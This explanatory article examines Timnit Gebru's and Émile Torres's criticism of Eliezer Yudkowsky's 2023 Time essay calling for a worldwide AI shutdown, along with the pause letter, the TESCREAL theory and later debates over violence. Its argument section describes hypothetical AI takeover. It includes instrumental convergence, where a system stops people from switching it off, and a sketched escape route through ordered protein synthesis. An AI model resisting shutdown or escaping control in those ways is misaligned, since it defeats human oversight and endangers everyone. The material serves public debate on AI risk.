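# Timnit Gebru's criticism of Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 Time essay and of rationalist warnings of AI doom

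## Yudkowsky's Time essay of March 2023 and its argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in Time on 29 March 2023, argued that an artificial intelligence (AI) much smarter than people, built with anything like current methods, would most likely kill everyone on Earth. Yudkowsky wanted governments to stop the largest AI projects everywhere, by force if necessary. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru is among the best-known critics of this way of thinking. She argues that attention should go to the harm AI companies already do. She and the philosopher Émile P. Torres trace both warnings of AI doom and promises of AI utopia to a bundle of ideologies they call TESCREAL. Gebru has said little about the essay itself, so the dispute is mostly about their broader outlooks.

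### Yudkowsky and Gebru

Yudkowsky helped found the field of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. He attended neither high school nor college. As Time recounted in a 2023 profile, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and started the community blog LessWrong in 2009. The people who gathered around LessWrong and his writings often call themselves rationalists. Many of them regard advanced AI as an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically diminish humanity's future. By April 2022, Yudkowsky no longer believed anyone would make advanced AI safe in time. He announced that MIRI's new mission was "Death With Dignity" and put humanity's chance of survival at 0%. In February 2023 he began telling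 the public that nobody should build advanced AI at all, first on a cryptocurrency podcast.

Gebru became known for research on discrimination by AI systems and on ways to document and audit them. She co-led Google's ethical AI team until December 2020, when, as MIT Technology Review reported, Google forced her out after a long disagreement over the release of a research paper. DAIR, the research institute she later founded and still directs, says in its biography of her that Google fired her for raising issues of discrimination in the workplace. The two accounts are compatible, and Gebru said at the time that she did not think her removal was only about the paper.

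*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) dealt with large language models, the AI models trained on huge amounts of text that later powered ChatGPT. It urged developers to weigh the environmental and financial costs of such models first, to document their training data carefully, and to pursue research "beyond ever larger language models". A stochastic parrot is a program that strings likely words together without understanding what they mean. Gebru was therefore questioning the race to build larger models two years before Yudkowsky's essay, on grounds that barely overlap with his. She was still sceptical that AI poses an existential risk in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), an interview given after she won a Right Livelihood Award.

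### The pause letter

Yudkowsky wrote his essay in answer to an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable language model open to the public, two weeks before the essay appeared. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose it if the labs would not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols that would make advanced systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", with outside experts auditing the protocols. The institute dates the letter 22 March, but the press took it up on the 29th, when Kahn (2023), writing in Fortune, counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve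 Wozniak. The count later passed 31,000.

The letter mixed two kinds of worry, asking about propaganda and lost jobs and, a sentence later, about "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity. Its first footnote cites the *Stochastic Parrots* paper in the same list as *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on how an AI might escape human control. Gebru and her co-authors did not welcome the citation and soon published a statement against the letter.

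Yudkowsky declined to sign for the opposite reason. He thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little, though he respected those who had signed and said a six-month moratorium "would be better than no moratorium". The letter discussed "human-competitive" AI, whereas he cared about what happens after AI becomes smarter than humans. He also thought six months was far too short. More than sixty years had passed between the first proposals for AI and the systems of 2023, and he guessed that learning to build a superhuman AI that does not kill everybody could easily take at least half that long, which would be thirty years or more.

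### The argument

The essay is about superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the nearer milestone, is a hypothetical system that does any intellectual task about as well as a person, or better. Yudkowsky begins by arguing that nobody can calculate in advance what a system of a given size will be able to do, so a lab might cross a critical threshold without noticing.

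Yudkowsky argues that if someone builds an AI smarter than humans, what it pursues will be close to a matter of luck. Engineers do not write a modern AI model line by line. They produce it in a training run, a long computation on many chips at once that adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the outputs score well, and they cannot read the system's aims from those numbers afterwards. Yudkowsky grants that engineers could in principle build in concern for people and for sentient life generally, but he denies that anyone knows how. He argues that the AI would not need to hate people or be conscious to be dangerous, because people are "made of atoms it can use for something else".

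Yudkowsky does not explain in the essay why an indifferent machine would use people's atoms. Two older ideas, both set out in Bostrom's book, provide the explanation. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence does not by itself make a system kind. Instrumental convergence is the observation that very different goals call for the same means: more resources, more computing power, and no interference from people who might switch the system off. Together, these ideas make Yudkowsky's premise much less odd. A system that is extremely good at pursuing a goal even slightly foreign to human interests has a reason to take what humans need and to stop them from objecting.

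Yudkowsky compares people fighting a far more intelligent AI to a ten-year-old playing the chess program Stockfish 15, or the 11th century at war with the 21st. Critics of particular doom scenarios tend to miss a point of the chess comparison, which is that an onlooker can be confident who will win without being able to predict a single move. Yudkowsky does sketch one route, in which an AI escapes into the physical world by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. A flaw in that route would not refute him, because he claims only that something far cleverer than people would find some route.

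Bridge builders have learned from bridges that fell down, but with a superintelligence, Yudkowsky writes, "you do not get to learn from your mistakes, because you are dead". Practice on weaker systems helps only up to a point, because developers cannot learn from a system too weak to defeat them how one strong enough to do so will behave. The method therefore has to work the first time it is used on a system that strong, and he thinks the field falls short even of the standards that apply to a bridge for a few thousand cars.

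Yudkowsky argued that alignment research was falling further behind the rest of the field, so more time alone would not solve the problem. OpenAI's stated plan was to have a future AI do the alignment research, which he thought ought to make any sensible person panic. DeepMind, he wrote, had no plan at all. By his account, many researchers privately shared his fears but kept working because they expected others to continue if they resigned. He therefore appealed to governments, since researchers could not end the race individually.

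Yudkowsky concludes that if someone builds a superintelligence "under anything remotely like the current circumstances", the death of everyone is "the obvious thing that would happen". Hostile summaries often drop the condition about current circumstances. He thinks humanity could survive making a superintelligence, given much more preparation and new scientific insight.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was spending that year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, gave one of the fairest early assessments of the argument in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*. He called Yudkowsky's position consistent, with conclusions that "follow neatly from premises", and found it more coherent than that of signatories who mocked GPT-4's abilities and still wanted a pause. But he could not fill in the causal steps between a GPT-5 training run and the sudden death of his children. He could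 imagine such a story, but he could equally imagine GPT-5 saving the world from some human stupidity, and he did not see why the first was a thousand times likelier. One of his readers replied that even odds of extinction would be reason enough to stop. That seems right, but Yudkowsky's essay gives a newcomer little help in deciding whether the odds are even or one in a hundred. In it, he mostly states his confidence and leaves the case for it to his other writings.

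### What Yudkowsky asked governments to do

The proposals follow from the claim that any sufficiently large training run, by anyone, could be the fatal one. In the order of the essay, he wanted governments to:

- Impose a moratorium on new large training runs that is "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions, including for governments or militaries. He might have spared AIs trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet, but would drop even that if it complicated matters.
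- Shut down all the large clusters of GPUs, the chips on which labs train their models, and all large training runs.
- Cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, and lower the cap over the years as more efficient algorithms get more out of the same chips.
- Make immediate multinational agreements, so that the banned work does not simply move abroad.
- Track every GPU sold.
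- Be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if intelligence shows a country outside the agreement building a GPU cluster, and fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the moratorium.
- Say openly in diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

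The last two items drew nearly all the criticism. The first targets a country outside the agreement, so Yudkowsky was proposing more than enforcing a treaty among its signatories. The nuclear item is easier to misread. He accepts the risk that a nuclear-armed state might retaliate for a conventional strike on its data center, but he nowhere suggests that anyone should launch a nuclear weapon. Within two days he had added notes saying so, along with a defence of lawful force by states. He does mean the ranking in the text, though. It is hard to fault if superintelligence kills everyone and nuclear war leaves survivors, but anyone who doubts that superintelligence would kill everyone will find it appalling.

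Under a copy of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do good by careful calculation, one commenter wrote that the plan made sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, put the chance of doom above 99%, but was "absolutely insane" for someone who put it below 20%. A fuller calculation compares the risk a strike removes with the risk it creates. Let *p* be the amount by which destroying one cluster lowers the chance that everyone dies, *r* the chance that the strike sets off a nuclear war, and *f* the share of humanity such a war would kill. Counting only people now alive, the strike saves lives on average if *p* > *r* × *f*. If *r* is 30% and *f* is one half, *p* has to exceed 15%, which someone much less certain of doom than Yudkowsky might accept. But *p* is only the part of the overall chance of doom that destroying one cluster removes, so if other states go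 on to build their own clusters, it may be tiny even for someone who agrees with Yudkowsky about everything else. The case for the proposal therefore depends as much on nearly all the major powers joining in as on the probability of extinction.

Efforts to restrict AI development, as the essay and the letter had urged, continued after 2023. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, later written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, contains a draft agreement to halt dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to current, safe applications. The Future of Life Institute moved closer to Yudkowsky's position in September 2025, when it published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support.

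### First reactions

The essay came up at a White House press briefing within a day. On 30 March Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the pause letter, and then about an expert from MIRI who had said that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter, including hers. Doocy went on, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Jean-Pierre said that a "comprehensive process" was in place and pointed to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights of October 2022. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* lists the blueprint's five principles, which cover safe and effective systems, algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation,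 and human alternatives. None of them concerns extinction, and they are much closer to Gebru's agenda than to Yudkowsky's.

Readers who already worried about AI were divided. On the Effective Altruism Forum, some wrote that the essay had moved them to tears, while others feared that it would alienate the public or discredit the cause. One commenter tested this by sending it to four friends with no connection to the movement. The first thought it sensible to slow AI development drastically, given what experts believed. The second also favoured safeguards but found the essay overwrought and thought its argument had missing links. Four friends are too few to show how the public would react, but the complaint about missing links matches Aaronson's.

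Some press coverage was harsher. The headline of Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* is a blunt but defensible reading of how the essay ranks the two dangers. The article goes further and says Yudkowsky asked the world to threaten to "nuke" countries that will not stop, which he had not written. Its other objections do not depend on that error. Vice argued that an airstrike by the United States or China on the other's data center would start a war, and that nuclear weapons exist now, whereas the AI that Yudkowsky feared did not. The article contrasted his picture of an alien mind with the phrase "stochastic parrots", credited to Gebru, and with the innocent Black people whom police had already jailed because of facial recognition. Vice drew this contrast itself, and Gebru does not comment in the article.

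## What Gebru said, and the argument behind it

Gebru does not seem to have answered the Time essay in detail. Her only explicit reference to it is a passing remark on a podcast in April 2024. Her other statements from the period concern the pause letter, Yudkowsky's circle, or, more generally, predictions that AI will save or destroy the world.

### The statement on the pause letter

On 31 March 2023, two days after the essay appeared, Gebru and three of her *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors, Emily M. Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published their statement on the pause letter. The statement does not mention Yudkowsky or his essay. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, and pointed out that they had proposed them in 2021. But in a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that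 cited their research*, they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. They called it dangerous to be distracted by "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse".

They objected to the hype partly for practical reasons. Someone who thinks there is a mind behind ChatGPT's sentences will trust them too readily, and may blame the machine for harm that a company caused. They also denied that the path to larger models was fixed and that society could choose only how fast to follow it. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported their argument that companies were choosing this path for profit. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they said they wanted regulators to require transparency and accountability and to end exploitative labour practices.

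The statement already contains the beginnings of the TESCREAL theory. The Servitor's *AI Ethics and Actions Beyond the Hype* quotes the statement's claim that hypothetical risks are "the focus of a dangerous ideology called longtermism". Longtermists hold that our actions matter most for their effect on the far future, when most of the people who will ever live may exist.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, replied that citing a paper means claiming its authors' support only for the sentence that cites it. The institute's FAQ also acknowledged discrimination, damage to workers and the concentration of economic power as harms of existing AI. The FAQ answers the charge that the institute denied present harms, but Mitchell's complaint was about priorities. Fox Business reported her as saying that ignoring "active harms right now" was a privilege some people did not have.

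### The cult comparison

On 1 April 2023 Gebru posted a link to "Death With Dignity", Yudkowsky's announcement a year earlier that MIRI expected humanity to lose. upcarta's *Timnit Gebru*, a page that collects her posts, preserves her comment. She urged people to read the announcement, compared the movement behind it to cults at the stage of mass suicide, and complained that such people get "billions, megaphones" and open letters that the press applauds. Time had published Yudkowsky's essay three days before, so she may well have had it in mind, but she does not mention it. She also groups Yudkowsky with the supporters of an open letter he had refused to sign that week.

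Yudkowsky's advice in "Death With Dignity" is different, though the title invites the comparison. He starts from the claim that humanity is not going to solve alignment. He proposes that people working on the problem judge themselves by how much they add to humanity's log odds of survival, rather than by whether they will succeed. If *p* is the probability that humanity survives, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log odds are the logarithm of that number. With logarithms to base 2, doubling the odds adds one unit, or one bit of dignity. Improving the odds from 1:1,000,000 to 2:1,000,000 therefore counts as much as improving them from 1:4 to 2:4.

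This measure gives even an extreme pessimist a reason to keep working. In the post, Yudkowsky rejects the idea that dying with dignity means accepting death and giving up, because giving up would not improve the odds. He also rejects extreme and unethical acts, arguing that none of them would really save the world. He had shown the same attitude in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, where he preferred a world that ends in a year to one that ends at once, because "maybe the horse will sing". The line comes from an old joke about a condemned man who wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to sing.

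Yudkowsky published the post on 1 April 2022 with an April Fools' label, which makes it harder to interpret. Near the end, he has an imaginary reader ask whether it is all a joke. He answers that of course it is, then calls it a preview of what he might need to say later, and leaves readers to decide which it is. So nobody should read the post as a straightforward statement of MIRI policy. But the Time essay, published a year later without such a label, is nearly as bleak, so Gebru had good reason to take the despair seriously.

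Her comparison with mass suicide fails because Yudkowsky tells his readers to stay alive and keep trying. It is harder to dismiss a milder comparison with a close community that gathers around a revered figure who predicts the end of the world. Her complaint about money and public platforms could be true even if both comparisons were wrong.

### "Two sides of the same coin"

Later in 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning pioneer of deep learning, wrote about the danger of "rogue AI" and cited Nick Bostrom. Gebru responded with a thread accusing Bengio of aligning himself fully with the TESCREAL bundle. She reproduced a 1996 email in which Bostrom claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Bostrom has apologised for the email, but Gebru considered the apology even worse. She also attacked Bostrom's interest in "dysgenic pressures" as an existential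 risk, the supposed danger being that less intelligent people will have too many children. The thread is about AI doom in general and does not mention Yudkowsky or his essay.

Torres mentions Yudkowsky in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru in 2023. Torres divides the TESCREAL community into accelerationists, who think AGI is unlikely to kill everyone, and doomers, of whom Yudkowsky is "maybe the best example". In Torres's account, both groups want a future in which people become digital and immortal and colonise space, but they disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. Gebru asks whether Yudkowsky had expected the singularity, the moment when self-improving AI leaves humans far behind, to happen in 2023. Torres replies that Yudkowsky had expected this long ago and had since become more anxious. Neither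 mentions the Time essay.

Gebru's own example is Elon Musk. In her telling, Musk helped fund DeepMind to bring about utopia, warned of apocalypse when Google bought it, and co-founded OpenAI to save humanity. When OpenAI grew close to Microsoft, he signed the pause letter and "the next day" announced his own AI company. She concludes that utopia and apocalypse are "two sides of the same coin". Her timing is inexact, since Musk announced xAI in July 2023, but he had registered the company in March, before the letter came out.

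She also recalls first hearing the argument more than ten years earlier, from someone who had come back from an effective altruism conference where the investor Peter Thiel had spoken. This person told her that AI was the most important thing to work on, because so many people might live in the future that even a minute chance of a superintelligence wiping people out outweighed everything else. Gebru thought this ridiculous. Many philosophers also distrust arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous stake. But Yudkowsky's argument in the Time essay is different. He thinks extinction is the expected result, so the deaths of people now alive are enough for his case, and a critic has to dispute the probability itself.

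Gebru finally mentioned the essay on 1 April 2024, while recording a podcast with Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research. They were discussing a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen that argues for developing AI without restraint. They opened with an April Fools' joke, announcing that they now believed in existential risk from AI. Later, while listing people who had belonged to the extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, Gebru struggled to remember Yudkowsky's name. She said that he was known for Harry Potter fan fiction, yet could write opinion pieces in Time about bombing data centers. As in her post the year before, she was objecting to who gets heard, and she did not discuss his reasoning.

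### The TESCREAL argument

The same month, the journal First Monday published Gebru and Torres's paper on the TESCREAL bundle. They had set out to write about eugenic thinking in the AGI movement, Gebru told the Truthdig audience, but they kept having to stop and explain who belonged to what. Bostrom alone was a transhumanist, had taken part in the extropian movement, and helped found longtermism. Torres suggested an acronym to save space. The paper is about why companies are trying to build AGI, so the Time essay can serve only as an illustration of its argument, which goes roughly like this:

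1. The race to build AGI grew out of movements that share members and funders, and that descend from twentieth-century eugenics.
2. The hope of utopia and the fear of apocalypse both depend on the belief that a godlike AGI is coming.
3. AGI has no defined task, so nobody can test whether it is safe.
4. Trying to build AGI, or to guard against it, draws money and attention away from the people whom AI harms now, and causes some of the harm.

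Gebru and Torres conclude that developers should give up on AGI. According to Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they recommend building well-scoped systems instead, each with a definite purpose.

Torres explains the link to eugenics by distinguishing two waves. In the first, early twentieth-century eugenicists tried to influence who had children so that traits they valued would spread over generations. The second began in the 1970s, when genetic engineering raised the prospect of altering individuals directly. Transhumanism began among the first-wave eugenicists, and its supporters want to go beyond improving humanity and create a superior posthuman species. Gebru expected only a faint connection between this tradition and AGI until she read Ben Goertzel, who co-wrote the first book on AGI and, by her account, wants AGI in order to create posthumans. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL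 Bundle*, the eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and the resulting systems harm marginalised groups.

Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which follows the paper closely, cautions that not everyone associated with the seven ideologies holds all the views described, and that many people who work on AI do not know how near they are to these ideologies. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan doubts that anyone learns much from the label.

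Little connects the Time essay to this ancestry beyond its author's biography. Yudkowsky was on the extropians' mailing list and is the central figure of the rationalists, but the essay is not about improving human beings. A belief's ancestry cannot show whether it is true, but it may help explain whose suffering a movement tends to overlook, which is mostly how Gebru uses it.

**Shared belief in superintelligence.** The essay is a much better illustration of Torres's picture of doomers and accelerationists as people who differ over the odds of surviving superintelligence. Yudkowsky once looked forward to the singularity and later came to dread it, but he believed throughout that superintelligence was possible. Even in the essay, he allows that humanity might survive building a superintelligence after enough preparation.

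The shared belief shows a resemblance between the groups that hold it, but it does not show that the belief is mistaken. The promoters and opponents of a nuclear power station also agree that the reactor would work, and one side may still be right about the danger. Gebru and Torres need separate grounds for thinking that no such AGI is coming.

*Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, goes further, arguing that the threat of apocalypse has not stopped people in the bundle from developing AGI but instead "animates their quest to develop it first". Gebru gives a similar account of OpenAI and Anthropic, in which each company's founders started it because they were alarmed by somebody else's AGI. This description does not fit the Time essay, in which Yudkowsky wants nobody to build a superintelligence.

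Globaia points out that AGI's builders do not agree on what it is. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and other companies have other definitions. To test a product for safety, an engineer needs to know what it is for, where people will use it and what counts as failure. Hospitals can check a program that reads chest X-rays against scans whose diagnosis they already know. Nobody can draw up an equivalent test for a machine meant to do anything, anywhere. Developers do test general models on thousands of particular tasks, which weakens the objection somewhat, but good results on those tasks are limited evidence of how a model will perform on tasks nobody thought to include.

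Yudkowsky nearly agrees with Gebru on this point, since he too thinks that nobody could safely test a superintelligence. The exemption he considered for AIs trained only on biology is close to what Gebru and Torres mean by a well-scoped system. Both he and Gebru think nobody should be building a system that can't be safely tested, but Yudkowsky expects it to be powerful enough to kill everyone, while Gebru sees companies selling badly specified products and wants to hold them responsible.

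In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru describes the people she worries about. They include Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's output, one of whom said that five months of the work had left him in such a state that he lost his family. She also mentions artists whose work companies took without asking, refugees at borders, and people whom the police accused because of faulty face recognition. A student had written to her institute after being falsely accused of handing in an AI-written essay. She says OpenAI boasted of its models' powers and then quietly withdrew its own tool for detecting AI-written text.

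She sees longtermism as the excuse, calling it "a secular religion that aligns very well with large corporations" because it asks billionaires to save humanity and lets them treat racial discrimination in their own factories as a small matter. By her account, when CNN asked the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton about her concerns, he called them minuscule compared with his own. She wants existing agencies to make companies disclose their training data and prove that they did not steal it. She also wants companies to use people's work only if they have opted in, and the workers behind AI to be properly paid.

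The reception of the Time essay partly supports Gebru, since its prediction of universal death reached the White House briefing room within a day, as few accounts of underpaid data workers do. The essay's content supports her less, because Yudkowsky asks governments to shut down every large cluster on which companies train the models she objects to, and it is difficult to see how that would suit large corporations. Her point about language is stronger. A company gains when the public believes its product is nearly godlike, even if the person who says so wants the company closed.

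### Torres's reading of the essay

Torres gave their own reading of the essay in the Truthdig article *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'* (2023). Torres had promoted longtermism for about a decade before turning against it in 2019. The article's title comes from an anonymous email, one of several menacing messages Torres reports receiving after becoming a critic.

Torres starts from Bostrom's claim that a minuscule reduction in existential risk may be worth more than billions of lives. In the Truthdig conversation, Torres cites an estimate of 10<sup>58</sup> possible future people. If each of them counts as much as a living person, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in a billion billion is worth 10<sup>40</sup> lives on average, which could justify almost any atrocity. Olle Häggström, a Swedish scholar broadly sympathetic to longtermism, illustrated the danger by imagining the CIA telling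 the president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying humanity. A president who took Bostrom's arithmetic literally might decide to kill everyone in Germany. Torres finds this "eerily similar" to what Yudkowsky advocates.

The resemblance is weaker than Torres suggests. Häggström's president acts on a tiny probability and a vast imagined future, whereas Yudkowsky thinks everyone now alive is likely to die. Torres also paraphrases the essay loosely, describing a treaty that allows strikes even at the risk of a "full nuclear exchange". Yudkowsky uses that phrase when ranking dangers, and asks nuclear powers to accept "some risk" of an exchange. Torres acknowledges that Yudkowsky calls only for conventional strikes, but asks why that matters if the result is a nuclear war.

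Torres's most damaging evidence is Yudkowsky's reply to a question on social media three days after the essay appeared: "How many people are allowed to die to prevent AGI?" Yudkowsky answered that enough people should survive, living near one another, "to form a viable reproductive population", with some margin for losses and a lasting food supply. As long as that held, he wrote, there was still "a chance of reaching the stars someday". Torres notes that such a population might number as few as 150 people, or 40,000 on a more cautious estimate. Even with the higher figure, on Torres's reading, 8,053,960,000 of the world's 8,054,000,000 people may die for a future in space.

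Torres quotes only the question and the answer from that exchange. Yudkowsky thinks AGI would kill the last 40,000 people too, so he was comparing the death of nearly everyone with the death of everyone, and on those terms the first is plainly less bad. But the question was about what is allowed, and he answered with a minimum number of survivors without saying how sure one would have to be that AGI would cause extinction. As a rule for governments, that would be monstrous unless extinction were otherwise almost certain.

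Torres is right that Yudkowsky cites the stars as a reason in his reply. But the essay appeals to concern for living children. Near the end of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Yudkowsky imagines himself and his partner holding each other because "maybe Nina will live", and warns policymakers that their own children will die too. A reader who doesn't care about space colonies could accept that argument if the prediction behind it were sound.

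Torres also fears that someone will act without waiting for a treaty. The article quotes leaked minutes of a late-2022 AI safety workshop in Berkeley. Participants suggested mailing bombs to DeepMind and OpenAI, a suggestion followed by "lol" in the minutes, and listed killing all AI researchers as a strategy. Torres admits it is unclear how serious they were. MIRI was not directly involved, though Yudkowsky reportedly went to an afterparty.

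Yudkowsky's own words are better evidence. He says he has never called for individual terrorism, and the essay asks for force by states. But when someone asked whether he would have supported bombing the Wuhan pathogen laboratory in 2019, he put the chance that the lab had killed a few million people at about 50%. He said that if he could do it secretly he probably would, "and then throw up a lot", but that if people were going to see it, the lost credibility on AGI would not be worth it. The question was hypothetical, and he added that he could think of better uses for a time machine. Still, his stated objection to open violence in that case was that it would hurt his cause, and Torres has reason to find that alarming in someone whose followers believe the world is about to end.

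## How Yudkowsky and other rationalists replied

Yudkowsky seems never to have answered Gebru by name. He has replied at length to people, many of them accelerationists, who accuse him of calling for violence. The replies to the TESCREAL theory came from other writers, most of whom addressed Torres more than Gebru.

### Lawful force and violence

In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's San Francisco home. Nobody was hurt. According to the Religion News Service article *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), the 20-year-old suspect had named Yudkowsky as an influence in a podcast interview that January. His parents and lawyer said he had a history of mental illness. Andreessen blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult".

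Yudkowsky condemned the attack and, on 13 April, published his fullest answer to the charge, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He argues that in a well-run state, force comes from a few known sources, and people can learn the rules and so avoid it. Someone who pays their taxes, for example, does not get shot. He says people ordinarily use the word "violence" for force that they can neither predict nor avoid. He doesn't claim that lawful force is always just, and in posts written soon after the Time essay, he had allowed that one could make a case for John Brown, who took up arms against American slavery. But he thinks most people are right to feel safer around someone who calls for a law than around someone who calls for street violence.

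Yudkowsky explained in 2023 that he had mentioned airstrikes because he had learned from George Orwell and Robert Heinlein that a writer who asks for a law should admit that it rests on force. He said he had also mentioned them because governments need to know in advance what would provoke a strike, since wars have started when one side misjudged what the other would fight over.

Yudkowsky also argues that unlawful violence could not prevent extinction. He says a ban has to hold everywhere, because a superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people in every other country. If one AI company closed, its rivals would buy the chips it would have bought. Shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die slightly later. He compares an attacker to a parent who kills puppies to try to cure a child's cancer, which would not work however desperate the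 parent was.

This answers part of Torres's worry that somebody would act alone. Yudkowsky asks his followers not to attack anyone, and gives a reason that should persuade even a follower without scruples. But his reason is a prediction about consequences, as it was when he discussed the Wuhan laboratory. One commenter objected that the man with the Molotov cocktail would not recognise himself in the parent with the puppies, because he may have thought that removing Altman would gain time. Another, who had reviewed the research on protests, was 80% confident that violent protests do not work but only 40% confident that they backfire. A third suspected that movements that succeed through violence hide it afterwards, which would skew the record. The evidence favours Yudkowsky's prediction, but less firmly than he suggests.

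The distinction fits a strike on a foreign country much less well. A country's laws bind even the people who object to them, but a treaty ordinarily binds only the states that sign it. Yudkowsky conceded this in 2023, when he called a strike on a non-signatory extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned that attack, so it is a poor precedent for *lawful* force. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

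In the 2026 post he considers the harder case of North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it built an unmonitored data center with stolen chips, he would have diplomats warn that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the building with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons, but he would accept the risk. Although North Korea's government could predict and avoid such a strike, the people who would die if it retaliated could not.

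Liron Shapira, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 50%, defended the essay in a debate with John Alioto, an AI engineer, in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* (2026). Shapira argued that the policy would lead to an airstrike only if somebody violated the treaty, so he thinks it misleading to call the whole policy a call for violence. Alioto answered that Shapira had misstated Yudkowsky's position, because Yudkowsky had made no exception for allies or for states outside the treaty. He added that people work in data centers.

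Alioto is right about the essay's text. Shapira's defence covers attacking a state that signs and then cheats. Yudkowsky has to appeal to necessity to justify attacking a state that never signed, and the strength of that appeal depends on his forecast of extinction. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan, which he called a horrible last resort.

He also complains that some accelerationists invented a quotation in which he proposes "bombing" data centers. Gebru used the same word on her podcast. The word is a fair paraphrase, since an airstrike is a bombing, but a listener would not learn from it that he was writing about governments enforcing an international ban.

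### Criticism on the forums

Some critics of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong shared much of Yudkowsky's outlook. One argued that people who know their estimate of the risk of doom is far higher than most experts' should be wary of extreme action, even after adjusting for the disagreement. Otherwise, the commenter reasoned, the most confident person ends up acting for everybody. The commenter added that Yudkowsky was only advising governments, which would also hear from more typical experts.

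On LessWrong, a commenter who put the risk of ruin at about 1% argued that a ban could mean hundreds of millions of avoidable deaths or more, because advanced AI might bring forward treatments for ageing. A reader replied that a 1% chance of killing eight billion people also amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The first commenter offered to support a ban in return for far more funding for radical life extension and for raising human intelligence, partly through genetics. The reply was that virtually everyone in AI alignment already wanted life-extension research funded.

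The exchange is a very good example of Torres's point that the opponents want the same future. It also supports Gebru's claim that eugenic themes persist in these circles. The first commenter worried about "dysgenic trends", and the other answered that parents who selected embryos for intelligence would soon more than reverse them. Two commenters do not speak for a whole forum, and Yudkowsky wrote nothing of the kind in the essay, but the commenters did discuss AI and eugenics together under a copy of it.

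### One movement with opposite aims

The fullest reply to the TESCREAL theory is a 2024 essay by Brennan, a rationalist. Brennan objects that the theory puts Yudkowsky and Andreessen in one movement, even though Yudkowsky wants AI research halted indefinitely and Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are to blame for the deaths of the sick and the starving.

Brennan grants that the concept has some use. Both men assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. An outsider may notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley no longer see, just as a medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats argue would notice that both sides believed in elections and free speech. But Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the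 beliefs of everyone in it, and treats anyone who accepts one of the seven ideologies as accepting them all. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

Torres has answered both points. In an FAQ about TESCREAL, they deny that every effective altruist belongs to the movement, and exclude those who work only on global poverty or animal welfare. That meets the objection but makes the theory less informative, because a movement that leaves out people with no interest in AGI or the far future will naturally look preoccupied with both. Torres told RNS, about doomers and accelerationists, that "family disputes can be vicious". Torres thinks effective altruists and accelerationists disagree about when society will be ready for superintelligence but want the same future.

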